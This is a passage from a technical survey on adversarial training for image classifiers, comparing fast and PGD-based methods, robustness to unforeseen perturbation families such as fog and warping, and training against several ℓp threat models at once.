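| CIFAR-100 | 22.88% | 20.72% | 21.56% | 21.75% |
| TissueMNIST | 48.56% | 46.75% | 47.06% | 48.15% |
| PathMNIST | 50.70% | 40.84% | 35.54% | 1.90% |

SORA loses between one and three points on the first three datasets and 15 on PathMNIST. Adding a second attack step recovers about five points on PathMNIST but raises the arithmetic to roughly 1.4 times that of a single-step method. SORA has higher clean accuracy than ten-step PGD on all four datasets, by 7.3 points on PathMNIST, so some of the lost robustness reflects a different balance between clean and robust accuracy.

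Teymourian and colleagues report that on Tiny-ImageNet with a wide 28-layer network, SORA reached 14.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, while N-FGSM reached 16.6%. This contradicts their description of SORA as the only fast method that consistently matches or surpasses the best results. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, they report 18.6% for SORA, three points above N-FGSM, but from a single run with no PGD network for comparison.

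The network can matter as much as the dataset. On CIFAR-10, NuAT's robust accuracy fell from 45.9% to 18.6% when Teymourian and colleagues switched to a closely related 18-layer design, and ZeroGrad's fell from 43.1% to zero on the wide network. A small vision transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches, was less prone to collapse. It reached 21.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM, almost the same as with two-step PGD. But on PathMNIST it reached 25.7% with SORA and 43.1% with two-step PGD.

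The robustness lost at larger radii is harder to judge. When Teymourian and colleagues trained networks at 8/255 and attacked them at five radii from 3/255 to 17/255, SORA trailed ten-step PGD by 0.4 to 2.8 points, with the largest gap at 17/255. Their results for training at 12/255 and 16/255 include no PGD network, so they show which methods avoid collapse but not how much robustness they give up.

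### Is the trade worthwhile?

A defender can use the computation saved by a fast method to train a larger network or train for longer. The fast method is better overall if this extra training would gain more robustness than the method loses. On CIFAR-10, LIET takes 2.7 times less time than averaged PGD and loses half a point. At this level of accuracy, 2.7 times the computation would add about half a point according to the scaling results of Debenedetti and colleagues, or about one point according to the formula of Bartoldson and colleagues. With equal computation, LIET would therefore match averaged PGD or do slightly better.

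FGSM-RS-CS is faster still, using 3.9 times less computation than averaged PGD, but it loses 1.9 points. Spending the saved computation would recover only 0.7 to 1.4 points by the same estimates. These estimates are rough because both scaling studies used larger networks, and small networks probably gain more from extra computation.

On an unfamiliar dataset, PGD with averaged weights is the safer choice if the defender has enough compute for one run. A fast method could be useful for preliminary experiments, or when even one PGD run would take too long. In either case, the defender should test the final network with AutoAttack, because ten-step PGD can miss a collapse in robustness.

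None of these comparisons covers the conditions that produced the highest robustness scores. The largest network is the wide 28-layer one, and no run uses synthetic images. It is unclear whether single-step training would stay stable with hundreds of millions of extra images, or whether the loss in robustness would still be half a point. Each test attack also comes from the same perturbation family as the training attack, so the scores do not show which method would hold up best against rotation, fog or any other unforeseen attack.

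## What happens when the attacker uses a different kind of perturbation?

Adversarial training against pixel noise usually gives some protection against other kinds of perturbation, but much less than training against those kinds directly. The amount of protection also varies with the kind of perturbation. One ImageNet network that resists pixel noise keeps 48% accuracy when an attacker overlays a pattern like wood grain, but only 2.5% when the attacker overlays coloured shapes.

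### Where the family enters the algorithm

Most of PGD works for any kind of change. Only three parts of the procedure in the first section are specific to ℓ∞ noise:

- **The step direction.** Taking the gradient's sign moves every value by the same amount, which raises the loss fastest when only the largest change counts. An ℓ2 attack follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length.
- **The projection.** For ℓ∞, the attack clips each value separately. For ℓ2, it shrinks the whole change in proportion until its length is within the limit.
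- **The radius.** The same value of ε allows very different attacks under the two measures.

Some perturbation families need a different search method. Projection is awkward for ℓ1 attacks because it has to keep the total change within the limit and every pixel value between black and white. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) uses the Frank-Wolfe algorithm instead. At each step, the algorithm ranks the pixel values by the size of their gradients and pushes the top ones to black or white until the total change reaches the limit. It then averages the result with those of earlier steps.

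Fog or warping can't be described as a small amount of noise on each pixel. In a 2023 revision of the same paper, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues write all such attacks in one form:

x_adv = A(x, δ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here δ is a set of controls and A is a function that applies them to the image x. In the fog attack, the controls are the inputs to an algorithm that normally generates random fog. In the elastic attack, they set how far and in which direction each pixel moves. Since A is differentiable, PGD can use the gradient of the loss with respect to the controls to adjust them as it would pixel noise. Ordinary ℓ∞ noise is the special case A(x, δ) = x + δ.

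The training loop never uses the formula for A, the set of allowed changes. As Dai and Mittal (2022) point out in *Learner Knowledge Levels in Adversarial Machine Learning*, adversarial training only needs a procedure that supplies attacked inputs. Methods that prove a model's robustness do need the formula. Choosing a procedure still means assuming a perturbation family, even if the defender never states it, because a procedure that adds fog produces only foggy inputs.

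### Algorithm, radius and family

A defender may be wrong about the attacker's search algorithm, the radius or the family. Errors about the family usually do the most damage.

Changing the attacker's search algorithm matters little if the search used in training was good, because the training objective covers the whole perturbation set. Kaufmann and colleagues tested an ImageNet network trained on ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255. Under attacks of 4/255, it kept 38.9% accuracy against PGD and 33.8% against two stronger attacks from AutoAttack. They ran the same test on DINOv2, a large network trained on unlabelled photographs without adversarial training. Its accuracy was 15.3% against PGD and zero against the stronger attacks, so it only appeared to resist PGD because PGD failed to find perturbations that fool it.

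A radius somewhat larger than expected tends to lower accuracy gradually, as it did for Teymourian and colleagues' PGD-trained network. Making one model robust across a wide range of radii is still difficult. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reviews earlier attempts and finds that new loss functions add little, while larger networks and groups of networks take too much computation.

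An attack from a different family may use only changes that were not included in training. For example, if an attacker shifts a picture sideways by one pixel, some values along a sharp edge between black and white change by the full 255 steps, far outside an ℓ∞ limit of 8. A person would hardly notice the shift, but the ℓ∞ training objective does not include it.

### Full, partial and no knowledge

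*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar et al., 2023) describes the defender's situation by comparing the attacks the defender knows about with those the attacker may use.

| Setting | Known and actual attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge | Identical | The defender trains against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ noise, and the attacker uses only those |
| Partial knowledge | Some overlap | The attacker may make any change that leaves a person's answer the same, and the defender knows only the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ ones |
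| No knowledge | No overlap | The defender prepares for invisible noise, and the attacker covers part of the picture with a visible patch |

In this scheme, attacks with different radii count as different attacks. A defender who trains on ℓ2 changes of up to 0.50 and meets one of 0.51 therefore lacks full knowledge, although the difference should hardly affect a good defence. Dai and colleagues consider partial knowledge the most realistic setting for image classifiers, since future attackers can use both today's attacks and new ones. Nearly all the robust accuracies in the previous sections come from tests in which the defender had full knowledge.

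### ImageNet-UA: training on one attack and testing on others

Kang and colleagues built ImageNet-UA to measure robustness to unforeseen attacks. They trained 48 networks of the same 50-layer design on 100 ImageNet classes, each against one of eight attacks at one of several radii. Three of the attacks were ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 noise, and a fourth was elastic warping. The other four were new:

- JPEG changes the frequency values in which the JPEG format stores a picture.
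- Fog covers the picture with fog placed to do the most damage.
- Snow adds flakes and adjusts their brightness and direction.
- Gabor overlays a striped, textured noise.

Training used 10 attack steps (30 for elastic warping) and testing used 200. The goal of each test attack was to make the network give a particular wrong answer, chosen at random.

Raw accuracies are hard to compare across families because a fog attack of a given size may simply be easier to resist than a snow attack. Kang and colleagues therefore compared every network with specialists. For each attack, they chose six sizes, from barely harmful to very damaging. At each size, they recorded the best accuracy that any network had reached after training on that same attack. A network's score against the attack is

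100 × (sum of its six accuracies) / (sum of the six best specialist accuracies)

The best specialists against ℓ∞ noise average 60.5% over the six sizes, so a score of 88.1 corresponds to an average accuracy of about 53%. A network's unforeseen-attack score is the mean of its scores against ℓ1, elastic, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor attacks. The radii below use the 0–255 brightness scale.

| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ score | Unforeseen-attack score |
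|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, radius 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| ℓ∞, radius 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, radius 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| ℓ∞, radius 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, radius 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, radius 1,200 | 82.3% | 72.9 | 46.8 |
| ℓ2, radius 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| ℓ2, radius 4,800 | 68.3% | 80.4 | 50.5 |

ℓ∞ training helps at every radius, since even the lowest unforeseen-attack score is more than twice that of ordinary training. But raising the radius from 4 to 32 lifts the ℓ∞ score from 72.1 to 88.1 and cuts the unforeseen-attack score from 42.3 to 31.8. Kang and colleagues conclude that at large radii, the network fits ℓ∞ noise at the expense of everything else.

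The network's worse classification of pictures in general does not seem to be the only reason the score falls. At a radius of 4,800, ℓ2 training lowers clean accuracy even further, to 68.3%, yet the unforeseen-attack score stays at 50.5.

ℓ2 training may carry over better because its perturbation set is more varied. Within a radius of 2,400, an attacker can shift all 150,528 values of a picture by about 6 steps each or turn some 88 of them from black to white. An ℓ∞ limit of 8 rules out the second option, which is closer to what a snowflake does. The score also favours ℓ2 training somewhat, because one of its six attacks is ℓ1 noise, a close relative. But ℓ2 training substantially improved results against every attack except fog, including elastic, snow and Gabor.

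A network that scores 50.7 is still only about half as accurate as the specialists. Training on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks together took twice the computation and raised the best score only to 50.9.

### More attacks in the 2023 revision

Kaufmann and colleagues expanded the suite to 19 attacks, 18 of them new, and tested networks on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The score uses eight core attacks. Four remain from the earlier version (JPEG, elastic, snow and Gabor), and the other four add wood-grain rings, coloured polygons (Kaleidoscope), coarse pixels, and shifted colour bands like those of a faulty screen (Glitch). The new score is the average accuracy at one medium size per attack and is no longer measured against specialists, so it cannot be compared with the earlier scores.

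| Network | Adversarial training | Clean accuracy | PGD, ℓ∞ at 4/255 | Average over eight unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50 | ℓ2, 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-base | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% |
| ViT-base | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | None | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
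| DINOv2, large | None | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |

ℓ2 training again beats ℓ∞ training on the same network. The revision does not repeat the finding that a large ℓ∞ radius is harmful, but it doesn't contradict it either. The unforeseen-attack average rose from 6.4% to 10.0% as the training radius went from 2/255 to 8/255, and Kaufmann and colleagues did not train ResNet-50 at larger ℓ∞ radii. In the earlier version, the decline came only after 8.

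The choice of network matters at least as much as the attack used in training. ConvNeXt-V2-large has no resistance to ℓ∞ noise, yet it scores almost twice as high as the ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50. Adversarial training still helps when comparing similar networks. A ConvNeXt the size of the one in the table scored 9.7% without it and 22.3% with it. DINOv2's first place is doubtful because all eight attacks use PGD to adjust their controls, and DINOv2's resistance to PGD on ordinary noise disappeared under a better search.

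These attacks are dangerous mainly because the attacker optimises them. When the eight core attacks used random settings instead, the first three networks in the table kept 55%, 41% and 43% accuracy, or about three quarters of their clean accuracy. Adversarial training therefore had almost no effect on the share of accuracy lost to random attacks, but a large effect on the share lost to optimised ones. An attacker also needs access to the model to do the most harm. A small vision transformer kept 6.5% accuracy when attackers could use its gradients, and 60% when they prepared the images on a ResNet-50 instead.

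Low scores would mean little if people couldn't recognise the attacked pictures either. Kaufmann and colleagues paid four people to label each attacked picture. The majority answer was right for 91.2% of attacked pictures, compared with 95.4% of clean ones. The Glitch attack was the exception, at 80.2%.

### MultiRobustBench: average and worst-case results

Dai and colleagues tested 16 published CIFAR-10 defences against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, 180 attacks in all. The types are ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ noise, two kinds of warping, colour shifts, two JPEG attacks, and changes limited by LPIPS, a measure that uses a network's internal features to estimate how different two pictures look. None of the defences had been trained on all of these attacks. As in ImageNet-UA, the scores compare each defence with specialists. Here the specialists are 18-layer networks that Dai and colleagues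 trained on each attack. But they calculate the ratio separately for every attack, so they can report both the worst ratio and the average.

A network trained on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ noise with extra data has the best average score, 67.76. A network trained only on ℓ2 noise with a million synthetic pictures comes second at 65.44, though its training covered less than 3% of the attacks in the test. So a defence built for one family can get about two thirds of the specialists' accuracy on average, at least on this set of attacks.

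The best worst-case score is 3.30. Since no specialist can exceed 100% accuracy, this defence has at most 3.3% accuracy against its worst attack. With ten classes, guessing at random or giving every image the same label yields 10% accuracy, so either would rank first by worst-case score.

That comparison shows that every defence fails badly against some attack, but it doesn't isolate the effect of an unknown family. The strongest ℓ∞ attacks in the test have a radius of 25.5/255, about three times the radius used to train the ℓ∞ defences. Some of the worst cases may therefore come from a larger radius rather than an unfamiliar family. Warping is clearly a weak point for all the defences. None had an average score above 38.5 against elastic attacks or 50.4 against the other warping attack.

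Spending more computation does not reliably help with the worst case. In experiments with networks trained on LPIPS attacks, Dai and colleagues found that:

- longer training raised the average score but lowered the worst-case score, because of elastic attacks;
- a million synthetic pictures raised the average to 69.14 and left the worst case about the same;
- networks of 18 and 34 layers generally did better than networks of 50 and 101 layers.

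The main way to raise robust accuracy against a known attack is to use larger networks and more training images. The last two results suggest that those gains don't automatically extend to other perturbation families.

### Does the starting network make a difference?

*A Guide to Robust Generalization*, the 2025 study of 1,440 ways to adapt existing networks, also measured how far robustness carries over to other perturbations. It trained all the networks on ℓ∞ attacks of size 4/255, then tested them on clean images, ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, and ordinary corruptions such as blur, snow and JPEG compression.

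The best set-up averaged 66% accuracy over the five conditions and six datasets. It used ConvNeXt-base, a convolutional network pretrained without adversarial training on a large labelled set of photographs, then fine-tuned for 50 epochs with the TRADES loss. With 5 epochs, the best average was 26%. Convolutional networks did best on all six datasets, although much recent work on robustness is about vision transformers. On two datasets, the best set-ups exceeded 80% in every condition.

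Larger networks did better in this study, but not in the experiments by Dai and colleagues. The experiments differ in several ways, so the cause is unclear. Large networks may overfit to the training attack when they are trained only on CIFAR-10, but not when they are pretrained on millions of varied photographs.

Networks that ranked high in one condition usually ranked high in the others, with an average rank correlation of about 0.8. This is encouraging, but the test conditions were fairly close to the training attack. One of the five used the same perturbation family and radius as training, and another used clean pictures. An ℓ2 perturbation of size 2, the limit in the test, changes each of a picture's 150,528 values by about 1.3/255 if spread evenly, which is well within the ℓ∞ limit used in training. The snow and blur were random rather than optimised. The study therefore gives little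 evidence about an attacker who deliberately uses warping or occlusion.

### Spam filters, malware detectors and text scoring

*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) found similar limits in text as well as photographs. It trained a spam filter, built on the language model BERT, on a limited class of text edits that included inserting characters. Against related edits it had never seen, such as changed spacing, the filter was almost as robust as one trained on all the attacks. The largest gap was 2.3 percentage points, and the narrowly trained filter did slightly better on two kinds of substitution. It was much weaker and less consistent against edits that work differently, such as changes to the text's encoding.

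Malware detectors trained against one kind of perturbation did not reliably become robust to another. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) compared PGD noise, which changes every pixel of the detector's input, with MalGuise, an attack that makes a few changes to a program while preserving its structure. Training on MalGuise gave no robustness against PGD, and training on PGD did not consistently help against MalGuise. Using a larger training radius did not make PGD training more reliable.

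Results for models that score texts are more mixed. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), training on one kind of word swap generally helped against other kinds. Training on inserted passages worked best against inserted passages and usually helped less against swaps. But in reward models, which score the answers of other language models, training on inserted passages helped against swaps more than PGD training did.

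In all three cases, how similarly two attacks work seems to matter more than whether the defender has seen the exact attack before. This helps a defender who knows roughly how attackers operate, but nobody has a reliable way to measure the similarity in advance.

### Is it fair to blame ℓ∞ training?

A defender of ℓ∞ training could answer that the network does what it was trained to do. The objective covers only ℓ∞ noise up to a stated radius, so failing against fog doesn't violate that specification, just as failing on X-rays wouldn't. Zhao makes the related point that a norm ball describes a threat and is not a full theory of what looks similar to people. The malware study likewise concludes that robustness is a property of a model paired with a threat, not of the model alone.

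Specifying the threat also makes robustness measurable. If any change that preserves the right answer counts, a tester can always propose one more, and no finite test can settle whether a model is robust. Benchmarks for unforeseen attacks face the same problem. Dai and colleagues note that the set of such changes is infinite, so they had to choose nine types. The choice of attacks affects the score. The ℓ∞-trained ConvNeXt averages 22.3% in ImageNet-UA, but its accuracy on single attacks ranges from 2.5% to 47.9%, so a different set of eight attacks could have given a very different average. Kang and colleagues also ask researchers not to train on the six test attacks, because the attacks would then no longer be unforeseen.

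This is a good defence of ℓ∞ accuracy as a measurement, but a weaker one of using it to choose a model for deployment, because attackers do not have to keep to the specification. Kang and colleagues give the example of online advertisers, who alter the pixels of their adverts to get past ad blockers trained on earlier adverts. If a developer facing such attackers picked the network with the highest ℓ∞ score in the first ImageNet-UA table, they would get the one trained at radius 16. That network scores 37.5 on unforeseen attacks, while an ℓ2-trained network scores 50.7 and is also more accurate on clean images.

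## Can one model be trained against several kinds of perturbation at once?

One model can learn to resist several kinds of perturbation, but it usually resists each kind less well than a model trained on that kind alone. The obvious way to train it also multiplies the computation needed to generate attacks by the number of kinds. For ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations, newer methods avoid most of that extra computation.

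### Union accuracy and two ways to train for it

Suppose the defender lists several perturbation sets, and the attacker may pick a different one for each input. Union accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly whichever set the attacker picks. It can't exceed the model's accuracy against the most damaging set, and it can be much lower. A model with 60% accuracy against each of two attacks has 60% union accuracy if both attacks succeed on the same inputs, but only 20% if they succeed on entirely different ones.

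Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proposed two strategies. Both run a separate attack for every family on every training input. The "max" strategy trains on whichever result has the highest loss:

min over θ of E [ max over i of max over δ in Sᵢ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The "average" strategy trains on all n results and averages their losses:

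min over θ of E [ (1/n) × sum over i of max over δ in Sᵢ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The max strategy matches union accuracy. With the average strategy, good results against most families can hide a weakness against one.

By the earlier count, a ten-step attack takes as much work as 20 forward passes and the weight update takes three more, so single-family training takes 23 per picture. With three families, the attacks take 60. The max strategy then updates on one altered picture, for a total of 63, or about 2.7 times the work of single-family training. The average strategy updates on all three, for a total of 69, or three times the work.

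Some perturbation families need more attack steps than others. Tramèr and Boneh found ten steps too few for a strong ℓ1 attack on CIFAR-10 and used 20, so adding ℓ1 to ten-step ℓ∞ training tripled the number of attack steps. They also saw no clear way to extend methods like free training to a union that includes rotations, because their rotation attack doesn't use gradients but tries ten random rotations and shifts and keeps the worst.

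### A problem where no classifier can resist both attacks

Tramèr and Boneh also proved that for some data, robustness to one family rules out robustness to another. In their example, the correct answer y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has one strong feature and d weak ones:

- The strong feature x₀ equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise.
- Each weak feature is y × η plus random noise with standard deviation 1, where η = α/√d and α is a constant.

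A single weak feature gives almost no information about y, but the sum of the weak features predicts y well because the noise mostly cancels out. The ℓ∞ attacker may change every feature by up to 2η, and the ℓ1 attacker may make changes whose total size is at most 2.

Take d = 3,072, α = 2 and p₀ = 95%. Then η is 0.036, and the ℓ∞ radius is 0.072. Two simple classifiers have these accuracies:

| Classifier | No attack | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ1 attack |
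|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the strong feature | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Sign of the sum of the weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.5% |

An ℓ∞ change of 0.072 is too small to make the strong feature negative when its value is +1, but it reverses the sign of every weak feature's average. The ℓ1 attacker can flip the strong feature by applying a total change of 2 to it alone. Spreading that change over the weak features would shift their sum, typically about 111, by only 2.

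Theorem 1 extends this to every possible classifier. When the ℓ∞ attack reverses the weak features of a +1 example, the strong feature points to +1 and the weak ones point to −1. When the ℓ1 attack reverses the strong feature of a −1 example, it produces the same pattern. The two kinds of attacked input follow the same distribution but have opposite correct labels, so no classifier can tell them apart.

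Let p be the probability that the classifier answers +1 on this pattern, and let q be the probability that it answers +1 on the opposite pattern. Its accuracies are then at most

- (1 + p − q)/2 against ℓ∞ attacks
- (1 + q − p)/2 against ℓ1 attacks

In this setting, a classifier's accuracies against ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks add up to at most 100%, so their average is at most 50%. A classifier that always answers +1 also averages 50%. One that reaches 90% against ℓ∞ attacks can reach at most 10% against ℓ1 attacks.

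A second theorem gives a similar result for ℓ∞ noise and small rotations or shifts. The features now form a grid, and a shift can hide the strong feature among the weak ones. If shifts of up to three pixels each way can move the strong feature to 49 positions, a separate classifier for each attack can keep its error below 10%, but any single classifier has an average error of at least about 42.5% across the two attacks.

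The theorems use artificial data, which Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge are much simpler than real data. One signal is concentrated in a single feature, another is spread faintly and equally over the rest, and the radii are large enough to reverse each signal completely. The result is also sensitive to the radii. In another of their examples, with an ℓ∞ radius a quarter smaller and an ℓ1 radius of 3, a nonlinear classifier gets at least 65% union accuracy. The theorems prove that a conflict between families is possible, but they don't establish how large it is for photographs.

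### The best boundary between two spheres

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell found a conflict between ℓ∞ and ℓ2 robustness in a different problem, where the two classes are concentric spheres with radii r₁ and r₂. The best boundary under ℓ2 is the sphere halfway between them. The best boundary under ℓ∞ is the set of points equally far from both spheres in ℓ∞ distance, which is not a sphere.

To find one point on the ℓ∞ boundary, place a cube on top of the inner sphere and enlarge it until its upper corners touch the outer sphere. The centre of the cube is on the boundary. If half the cube's width is Δ and the inputs have d values, the corners satisfy

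(d − 1)Δ² + (r₁ + 2Δ)² = r₂²

For radii of 1 and 3, Δ is 0.65 when d = 10, 0.26 when d = 100 and 0.05 when d = 3,072. It shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. An ℓ2 attacker who starts at the top of the inner sphere needs to move only Δ to reach the boundary, whereas the halfway sphere is a distance of 1 away.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell conclude that, in general, no single boundary can be optimally robust in all norms. In this example, that holds only if "optimal" means the largest possible ℓ∞ margin at every point. If every input has the same radius, as in standard adversarial training, the halfway sphere is the best boundary for both norms. Reaching it takes an ℓ2 change of at least 1, so some value must change by at least 1/√d, or 0.018 for 3,072 values. No boundary can guarantee a larger ℓ∞ radius, because some points on the two spheres differ by only 2/√d in every value. The sphere example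 therefore explains why an ℓ∞-trained model may be weak against ℓ2 attacks, but not why a model trained on both norms would have to be weak against them.

### What happened on real pictures

Tramèr and Boneh tested both strategies on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For the ceiling in the table, each single-family model is tested against the attack it was trained on, and the lower accuracy is used. A model trained on several families could match this ceiling only if learning the additional families did not reduce its accuracy. The last column gives the union accuracy of the best single-family model.

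| Dataset and attacks | Ceiling | Max | Average | Best single-family model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 66.2% | 61.1% | 59.4% | 53.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and rotation | 71.0% | 65.7% | 65.2% | 8.7% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ and rotation | 91.4% | 83.8% | 82.9% | 0.2% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 | 71.8% | 52.4% | 49.9% | 6.8% |

Training on several families helped in every case, and by a huge margin when one of them was rotation. Error was usually 5 to 10 points higher than for specialised models, which is a much weaker conflict than the total one in Theorem 1.

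The CIFAR-10 models in these tests reached 100% accuracy on the training set, so they could fit several perturbation families at once. The drop in accuracy appeared on new images, which suggests a shortage of data or of learnable robust features rather than an outright contradiction between the attacks.

The large loss on the last row has a more specific cause. A network can resist ℓ∞ attacks on MNIST by ignoring pixel values below 0.3, the most a black pixel can reach at the usual radius. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attack can push a few pixels past 0.3, but the gradient for a black pixel is zero, so PGD, unlike gradient-free attacks, can't find which pixels to change.

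The effect was largest for the model trained only on ℓ∞ noise. Its accuracy was 78.1% under ℓ2 PGD and 14.0% under a gradient-free ℓ2 attack. The model trained with the max strategy also reached a low training loss partly by masking its gradients. Its accuracy was 72–76% under the gradient attack for each of the three norms, but its union accuracy was 52.4% once Tramèr and Boneh added other attacks, including gradient-free ones.

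### Noise combined with rotation

Union accuracy covers only attackers who use one perturbation family per picture. Tramèr and Boneh also tested an attacker who mixes two families, for instance 30% of the permitted rotation with 70% of the permitted noise.

Against a linear classifier, an attacker gains nothing by mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise instead of using the stronger attack alone. If the full ℓ∞ attack lowers the score by 1.0 and the full ℓ1 attack lowers it by 0.8, any mixture lowers it by an amount between 0.8 and 1.0.

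Rotation is different because its damage doesn't grow in proportion to its size. Suppose a picture has a score of 1.1, and full-strength noise and the worst shift would each lower it by 1.0. Neither attack alone changes the answer. But the worst shift may be so small that it uses only 4% of the allowance. The attacker can then add 96% of the noise, and the score falls to 1.1 − 1.0 − 0.96 = −0.86.

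The experiments followed this pattern. Mixing noise with rotation cut the accuracy of the max-trained models from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST and from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10. Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise on CIFAR-10 cut it only from 61.1% to 58.0%. Since an attacker has no reason to use only one family at a time, union accuracy can overstate robustness even when the defender has listed every family correctly.

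### One search through all the sets

The max strategy runs each attack to the end before comparing them. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, compare them at every step instead. Their method, multi steepest descent, works like this:

1. Compute one gradient at the current altered picture.
2. Use it to make three candidate steps, one each for ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1, and project each candidate into its own perturbation set.
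3. Keep the candidate with the highest loss and continue from there.

The search can start in one set and finish in another. Each step needs three forward passes to compare the candidates but only one backward pass, so the attack takes about twice as much computation as a single-family attack rather than three times as much.

On CIFAR-10, with radii of 0.03 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1, multi steepest descent reached 47.0% union accuracy, compared with 40.6% for the average strategy and 34.9% for max. On MNIST it reached 58.4%, compared with 42.1% for max and 34.9% for average. Max and average were also hard to tune. On MNIST, only 10% of the settings that Maini and colleagues tried for max gave more than 40% accuracy, while about 40% of the settings for multi steepest descent gave more than 50%.

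A later comparison did not reproduce the CIFAR-10 advantage, though the saving in computation remains. In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single ℓp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, Croce and Hein (2021) trained the same kind of 18-layer network with nearly the same radii and got 44.0% for max and 43.9% for multi steepest descent. They used a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, which may have removed the tuning problem.

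### Training on the two extremes

Croce and Hein reduced the work further by leaving out ℓ2. A linear classifier that withstands all the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ changes also withstands every mixture of them, for the reason given above. These mixtures fill the convex hull of the two sets, which is the smallest region without dents that contains both. With an ℓ1 radius of 12 and an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the hull contains every ℓ2 change up to about

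√(12 × 8/255) ≈ 0.61

The convex hull of the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls contains the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 that is usually used on CIFAR-10. A linear classifier robust to the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ perturbations would therefore also be robust to ℓ2 perturbations of that size, without training on them. The two balls alone would cover ℓ2 changes only up to 0.22. Deep networks are not linear, but Croce and Hein found that the networks' ℓ2 robustness closely matched the prediction from the hull as the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ radii varied.

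The E-AT method runs one attack per batch, either ℓ1 or ℓ∞, and selects each with a probability proportional to the model's recent error against it. If the model currently gets 60% of ℓ1-attacked pictures wrong and 30% of ℓ∞-attacked ones, about two thirds of the batches get the ℓ1 attack.

The table compares the methods on an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network. The fine-tuning runs started from a network that had already gone through ℓ∞ training, which took 151 seconds per epoch and gave 7.7% union accuracy.

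| Method | Seconds per epoch | Union accuracy, 3 epochs of fine-tuning | Union accuracy, full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of three families at random | 161 | 41.0% | 40.4% |
| Average | 479 | 40.6% | 40.1% |
| Max | 466 | 42.2% | 44.0% |
| Multi steepest descent | 306 | 42.6% | 43.9% |
| E-AT | 160 | 42.2% | 42.4% |

In fine-tuning, the last three methods differ by less than the variation between runs, and E-AT takes about a third as long as max. In full training, E-AT scores 1.6 points lower.

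Fine-tuning also makes this training practical for very large networks. Croce and Hein fine-tuned a network from Gowal and colleagues that had 65.6% accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks and 8.1% against ℓ1. After three epochs of E-AT, those accuracies were 54.3% and 58.3%, and union accuracy had risen from 8.1% to 51.2%. On ImageNet, one epoch raised a small vision transformer's union accuracy from 2.7% to 26.7%, while clean accuracy fell from 72.8% to 68.0%. These epoch counts exclude the computation used to train the original robust networks. Starting from an ordinary network did not give competitive robustness.

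### Results since 2024

Even brief fine-tuning on ℓ1 attacks destroys some of a network's existing ℓ∞ robustness. *RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) reduces this loss of robustness with an extra penalty. For images that the network classifies correctly under the ℓ∞ attack, the penalty pulls its output under the ℓ1 attack towards its output under the ℓ∞ attack. The fine-tuned networks reach up to 53.3% union accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 29.1% on ImageNet. An 18-layer network trained from scratch reaches 44.6%, barely above Croce and Hein's result for max. The method runs both attacks on every batch, so it saves less computation than E-AT.

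*S2O* (2026) extends Jiang and Singh's method with a penalty on correlations between the network's weights. The table gives its union accuracy on CIFAR-10 at two sets of radii, both with an ℓ1 radius of 12.

| ℓ∞ radius | ℓ2 radius | E-AT | Max | RAMP | RAMP with S2O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.5 | 55.4% | 56.4% | 59.1% | 59.9% |
| 8/255 | 1.5 | 25.5% | 35.6% | 37.1% | 37.5% |

*S2O* improves on RAMP by less than a percentage point, though it describes its results as the best so far. In the second row, the ℓ2 radius of 1.5 is far outside the 0.61 that the convex hull covers, and E-AT's accuracy against ℓ2 attacks drops to 25.5%, which determines its union accuracy. Leaving ℓ2 attacks out of training is therefore a good shortcut at the usual radii but a poor one at larger ones.

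Changing the network's design may help more. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) sends each picture to a suitable mix of specialised subnetworks. It reaches 18.2% union accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 15.2% for multi steepest descent, and 39.7% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, compared with 35.8%.

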